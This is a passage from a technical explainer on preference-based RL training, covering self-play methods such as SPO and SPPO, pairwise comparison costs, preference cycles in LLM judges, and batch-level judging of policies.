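3. The average result becomes the reward, with a win counting as 1 and a loss as −1. The program divides this reward equally among the trajectory's steps.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy, and the new trajectory replaces the oldest one in the queue.

A 100-step trajectory that beats seven of ten opponents gets a reward of 0.4, or 0.004 per step. By the formula above, the standard error of its win rate is at most 0.16 with ten opponents and 0.05 with 100.

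The queue works only when all the trajectories share a context. With a language model, you would need several fresh responses to each prompt, because an old answer to one prompt isn't a meaningful opponent for a new answer to another.

#### The case for intransitive preferences

Swamy and colleagues want to avoid reward models because a reward model ranks all trajectories in a single order. In the earlier preference cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. A reward model trained on limited data would probably give one of them a slightly higher reward by chance. Optimising against that model could then produce the same response almost every time, even though two-thirds of labellers prefer one of the others to it.

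SPO instead trains toward a minimax winner, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In this example, the minimax winner produces A, B and C equally often. Suppose the policy currently produces A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. Counting a tie as half a win, A has a win rate of 0.50, B has 0.43 and C has 0.57. Training therefore makes C more likely, offsetting the excess of A. If C later becomes too common, B gets the highest win rate and training makes B more likely.

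Finding such a balance normally takes two competing policies, and training them against each other tends to be unstable. Swamy and colleagues prove that one policy playing against itself is enough, because every win for one side is an equal loss for the other. They also prove that standard RLHF and DPO don't produce the minimax winner for some preferences.

The self-play guarantee applies to the average of all the policies produced during training. The latest policy may still be circling that average. The practical version of SPO keeps the single policy that performs best on validation data, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to that policy.

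#### What the experiments found

In one test, with three options and simulated groups of labellers whose pooled preferences formed a cycle, SPO came very close to the minimax winner, while the reward model's policy settled on a single option. Another test used preferences about where a simulated four-legged robot finished. These preferences formed a cycle over directions and favoured positions far from the robot's starting point. During training, SPO's finishing positions traced full circles, as the symmetry of the preferences implied they should.

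Swamy and colleagues also tested SPO on preferences based on a true reward. With correct labels, SPO generally matched or outperformed a reward model that kept training on new comparisons. With some labels flipped at random, SPO matched the reward model in some environments and did noticeably worse in others. A reward model averages noise across similar trajectories, whereas SPO can average only over the opponents in its queue.

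A program supplied the comparisons in these experiments, so they took no human effort. With a queue of 100, a person would have to make 100 judgements for every new trajectory.

### Win rates for language models

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, developed a similar method for language models, called SPPO. For each prompt, the policy generates K responses, and a small preference model called PairRM estimates the probability that each would beat each of the others. A response's score ŵ is its average winning probability against all K responses, counting a comparison with itself as one half. Training then minimises

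$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\eta\left(\hat w-\tfrac12\right)\right)^2$$

where π_t is the policy at the start of the round, π_θ is the policy being trained and η sets the size of the change. A response becomes more likely if its win rate is above one half and less likely if it is below.

The one half replaces a normalising term that is harder to calculate. In the exact update, this term is (log Z)/η, where Z is the average of e^(ηw) over the policy's responses. It equals one half if every response wins half the time and is higher otherwise. Suppose there are two equally likely responses with win rates of 0.4 and 0.6. With the published η of 1,000, the exact term is 0.599, which would double the probability of the better response. The simplified formula's target is e¹⁰⁰ times that response's current probability, which is already one half, so training can move towards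 the target but never reach it.

#### Two samples or five

Wu and colleagues describe a test in which they estimated the win rate from two, three or five responses, and they report results for two and five. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for three rounds and compared its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0. A length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to favour long answers:

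| Round | Length-controlled, K = 2 | Length-controlled, K = 5 | Uncorrected, K = 2 | Uncorrected, K = 5 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 23.85% | 24.79% | 23.53% | 23.51% |
| 2 | 26.91% | 26.89% | 27.24% | 27.62% |
| 3 | 28.26% | 28.53% | 28.22% | 31.02% |

The length-controlled results are almost the same. The uncorrected gap of 2.8 points in the third round is also uncertain, because each win rate has a standard error of up to about 1.6 points. The model trained with K = 5 wrote answers about 10% longer in that round, which may explain some of the gap.

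This result doesn't show that two opponents give an accurate score. Even for K = 2, the policy generated five responses, and PairRM compared all five to pick the best and the worst. Only those two entered the training loss and were used to decide how strongly to train on the pair.

The pair also consisted of the best and worst responses rather than two random ones. If the best response beats the worst 90% of the time, their estimated win rates with K = 2 are 0.7 and 0.3. Those numbers measure the gap between the extremes rather than a win rate against the policy's typical response. PairRM also returns probabilities instead of single votes, which removes much of the noise that makes small K unreliable with human labels. A better test would generate only K responses in each condition and train on all of them.

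### The cost of comparing all pairs

When every member of a group meets every other, accuracy improves slowly and the number of comparisons grows quickly:

| Group size | Opponents for each | Comparisons in the group | Largest standard error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 7 | 28 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 15 | 120 | 0.13 |
| 64 | 63 | 2,016 | 0.06 |

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* reduces the number of comparisons for agents that repair software. The agent's own language model compares only attempts with the same test result. In groups of fewer than five, it compares every pair. Larger groups follow a schedule like a Swiss chess tournament, in which each round matches attempts with similar numbers of wins. This cuts the number of comparisons from 28 to 20 for a group of eight but doesn't reduce it for a group of six.

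This schedule mostly compares strong attempts with each other, so the method uses Bradley-Terry scores instead of raw win rates and gives strong preferences more weight than slight ones. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* explicitly avoids treating these scores as a common scale across tasks.

Because small score differences may be noise, the method doesn't adjust attempts whose scores lie within half a standard deviation of the group's average. In the main version, it adjusts the others only if they failed the tests, adding or subtracting at most 0.15, so a failed attempt can never earn more than a successful one. The adjustment is most useful when every attempt fails, because the agent would otherwise learn nothing from identical test results.

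On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, this raised the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter model from 32.1% to 34.7%. In a shorter experiment, the full method reached 33.2%, compared with 31.0% using test results alone and 30.9% with random adjustments of the same size. The rankings therefore seem to contain useful information. But the judge could see a known correct solution during training, an advantage that people comparing open-ended answers don't have.

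### When comparisons within a group contradict one another

*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found preference cycles in roughly 5% to 9% of groups of four when language models acted as judges. It treats these cycles mainly as random judging errors, whereas Swamy and colleagues treat cycles as preferences that a policy should respect.

Their method looks for the largest set of judgements that contains no cycle. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D and the judge gets every comparison right except that it prefers D to A. A and B then have two wins each, while C and D have one each, so win rates can't separate A from B or C from D. Removing the judgement that D beats A breaks every cycle. Subtracting losses from wins then gives scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2, which restore the true order.

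Finding the largest such set is slow for big groups, so the program uses an approximate method that takes under a millisecond for eight responses. The judge still has to make all the comparisons first.

For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, this approach scored 52.9% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, compared with 51.6% for ordinary win rates. Each figure is the average of five training runs with a standard deviation of about one point, so the gain is about twice its standard error. The advantage of comparisons over absolute scores depended on the task. Scoring each response separately from 1 to 10 reached 48.4% on Arena-Hard, but on the first turn of MT-Bench, a test of conversation, it scored 7.93, compared with 7.58 for ordinary win rates.

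Cycles reveal only some errors. If the judge swaps two neighbours in the true order and gets everything else right, its ranking is consistent but wrong. A judge that consistently favours long answers may also produce no cycles. If each judgement independently has a 3% chance of being wrong, about 9% of groups of four would contain a cycle, and with a 10% chance, about 25% would.

Whether to remove a cycle depends on its cause. If the same judge repeats the comparisons, a cycle caused by random error should often disappear, while one caused by a real conflict between groups of people should persist. Random error is the more plausible cause when a single language model applies one standard. Removing a cycle from pooled human labels, however, could erase a real disagreement.

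### Using a group to train a separate scorer

Another way to avoid the quadratic growth in comparisons is to use them only while training a model that scores one response at a time. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this with a language model that writes a critique of a response, then scores it. The scores vary between attempts because the model writes a new critique each time.

For each human comparison, the model scores the preferred and rejected responses several times each. The program rewards each score according to how it compares with the other response's scores. The preferred response's "opponents" are therefore repeated scores of a single rejected response. Adding more of them reduces the effect of randomness in the model's scoring but provides no evidence about other responses.

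One version of the reward was the average winning probability, calculated by applying the logistic function to each score difference. Training with this reward collapsed. If the preferred response scores 7 and the rejected one 5, the reward is 0.88. Changing the scores to 9 and 3 raises it to 0.998, even though the order was already right. The training algorithm also rescales rewards within each group, which can turn tiny remaining differences into large updates.

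The best version compared each score with the other group's average and gave a reward of 1 for being on the correct side and −1 otherwise. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Think Before You Score* with a model that scores images. Average win probabilities pushed its scores towards the ends of the scale, up for preferred images and down for rejected ones. They also switched to comparing each score with the other group's average. Once a score is on the correct side by a required margin, widening the gap does not increase the reward.

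Song and colleagues tested groups of two, four and eight scores with an 8-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy on two reward-model benchmarks was 71.6%, 74.0% and 73.7%, respectively. Most of the increase from two to four came from JudgeBench, where accuracy rose from 66.5% to 70.0%. JudgeBench has only 350 comparisons, so that increase is about 12 more correct answers. These results give little reason to use eight scores, but they don't establish that four is the right number in general.

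After training, the model assesses each response once, so eight responses to a prompt need eight assessments. Song and colleagues compare this with the 32 comparisons needed by an existing pairwise method that gives each response four opponents. Comparing all 28 pairs once would take fewer comparisons than that, so part of the saving comes from the pairwise method's inefficient schedule. In a separate test against another pairwise model, judging time fell from 560 to 210 seconds per training step.

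The resulting score no longer depends on which other responses are in the batch. But the training comparisons only rank responses to the same prompt, so they still don't determine the zero point or make scores comparable across prompts.

### Comparing whole batches

A win rate records how often a trajectory wins and ignores how much better it is. This can make the worse of two policies look better. In an earlier example, one policy earned a reward of 10 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, averaging 2.0, while another always earned 1.8. Call them the risky and the steady policy. If a Bradley-Terry labeller compares one trajectory from each, the risky policy wins with probability

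$$0.2\,\sigma(10-1.8)+0.8\,\sigma(0-1.8)\approx 0.31$$

So 69% of the labels favour the policy with the lower expected reward. Collecting more labels only gives a more precise estimate of the other policy's 31% win rate, as does comparing every possible pair across a batch from each policy.

The logistic function causes this reversal because it levels off when the reward gap is large. A reward of 6 would already beat 1.8 about 99% of the time, so raising it to 10 barely changes the labels. The reversal also requires the reward gap between the two policies' trajectories to have a skewed distribution. If the gap varies symmetrically around its average, the policy with the higher expected reward wins more than half the time.

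Swamy and colleagues note that when a reward function explains the preferences, the minimax winner is the policy that maximises it. This is consistent with the example, because a policy that could freely choose its trajectory would earn 10 every time. The problem arises when we choose between two imperfect policies.

#### Averaging before judging

Suppose a judge instead looks at n trajectories from each policy and compares their average rewards. If the judge applies the same logistic function to the difference between the averages, the risky policy's chance of winning rises with n:

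| Trajectories from each policy | Chance that the risky policy's batch wins |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 31% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 4 | 51% |
| 8 | 53% |
| 16 | 54% |
| Unlimited | 55% |

Averaging first lets an occasional reward of 10 count in full. In a batch of 16, the risky policy typically earns 10 about three times, which brings its average close to 2.0. The gap between the averages is then small, and the logistic function is nearly linear for small gaps, so it no longer cuts off much of the advantage.

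A training program could use such judgements without a reward model. It could make a small random change to the policy, compare a batch from the changed policy with one from the original, and move towards the policy that produced the better batch. This would require knowing only which batch is better, not by how much.

Larger batches don't make that direction easy to detect. When the gap Δ between two policies' expected rewards is small, the better policy wins large-batch comparisons with probability of about 1/2 + Δ/4. For this to exceed one half by two standard errors, the number of judgements has to be about

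$$N=\frac{16}{\Delta^2}$$

The gap of 0.2 in this example requires 400 judgements, and a gap of 0.02 requires 40,000. Small changes to a policy tend to produce small gaps, so a cautious training program could need a very large number of judgements.

#### Can people judge a batch by its average?

The calculation assumes that a judge can see every reward and average them. A person sees only the behaviour, and may judge a policy by its most typical trajectory, its worst or its best. With 16 trajectories from each policy, a person who compares the most typical or the worst trajectories prefers the steady policy more than 99% of the time, while one who compares the best trajectories prefers the risky policy 97% of the time. Larger batches make each of these preferences more consistent, whether or not it is correct.

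The best-trajectory rule happens to pick the better policy here, but it would often pick the worse one if the risky policy earned 10 only a tenth of the time. The risky policy's expected reward would then be 1.0, well below the steady policy's 1.8, but a batch of 16 would still contain at least one reward of 10 about 81% of the time.

Comparing batches also takes more effort. Two batches of 16 clips like those in Christiano and colleagues' study contain 32 to 64 seconds of video, far more than a single pair. An interface like Kompatscher and colleagues' can make patterns easier to notice by showing many robot movements side by side. Reading 32 long answers from a language model would take much longer, and readers might skim or remember only the most striking ones.

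We can't infer how reliably people judge batches from how often they agree on single pairs. Seeing more examples could make their judgements steadier, but the extra work could make them less careful. Repeating a batch comparison after a few days would measure consistency, but someone who always judges a batch by its best trajectory could be perfectly consistent and still favour the wrong policy. A stronger test would use simulated tasks with known rewards and include pairs of batches in which the one with the higher average reward has the worse typical trajectory.
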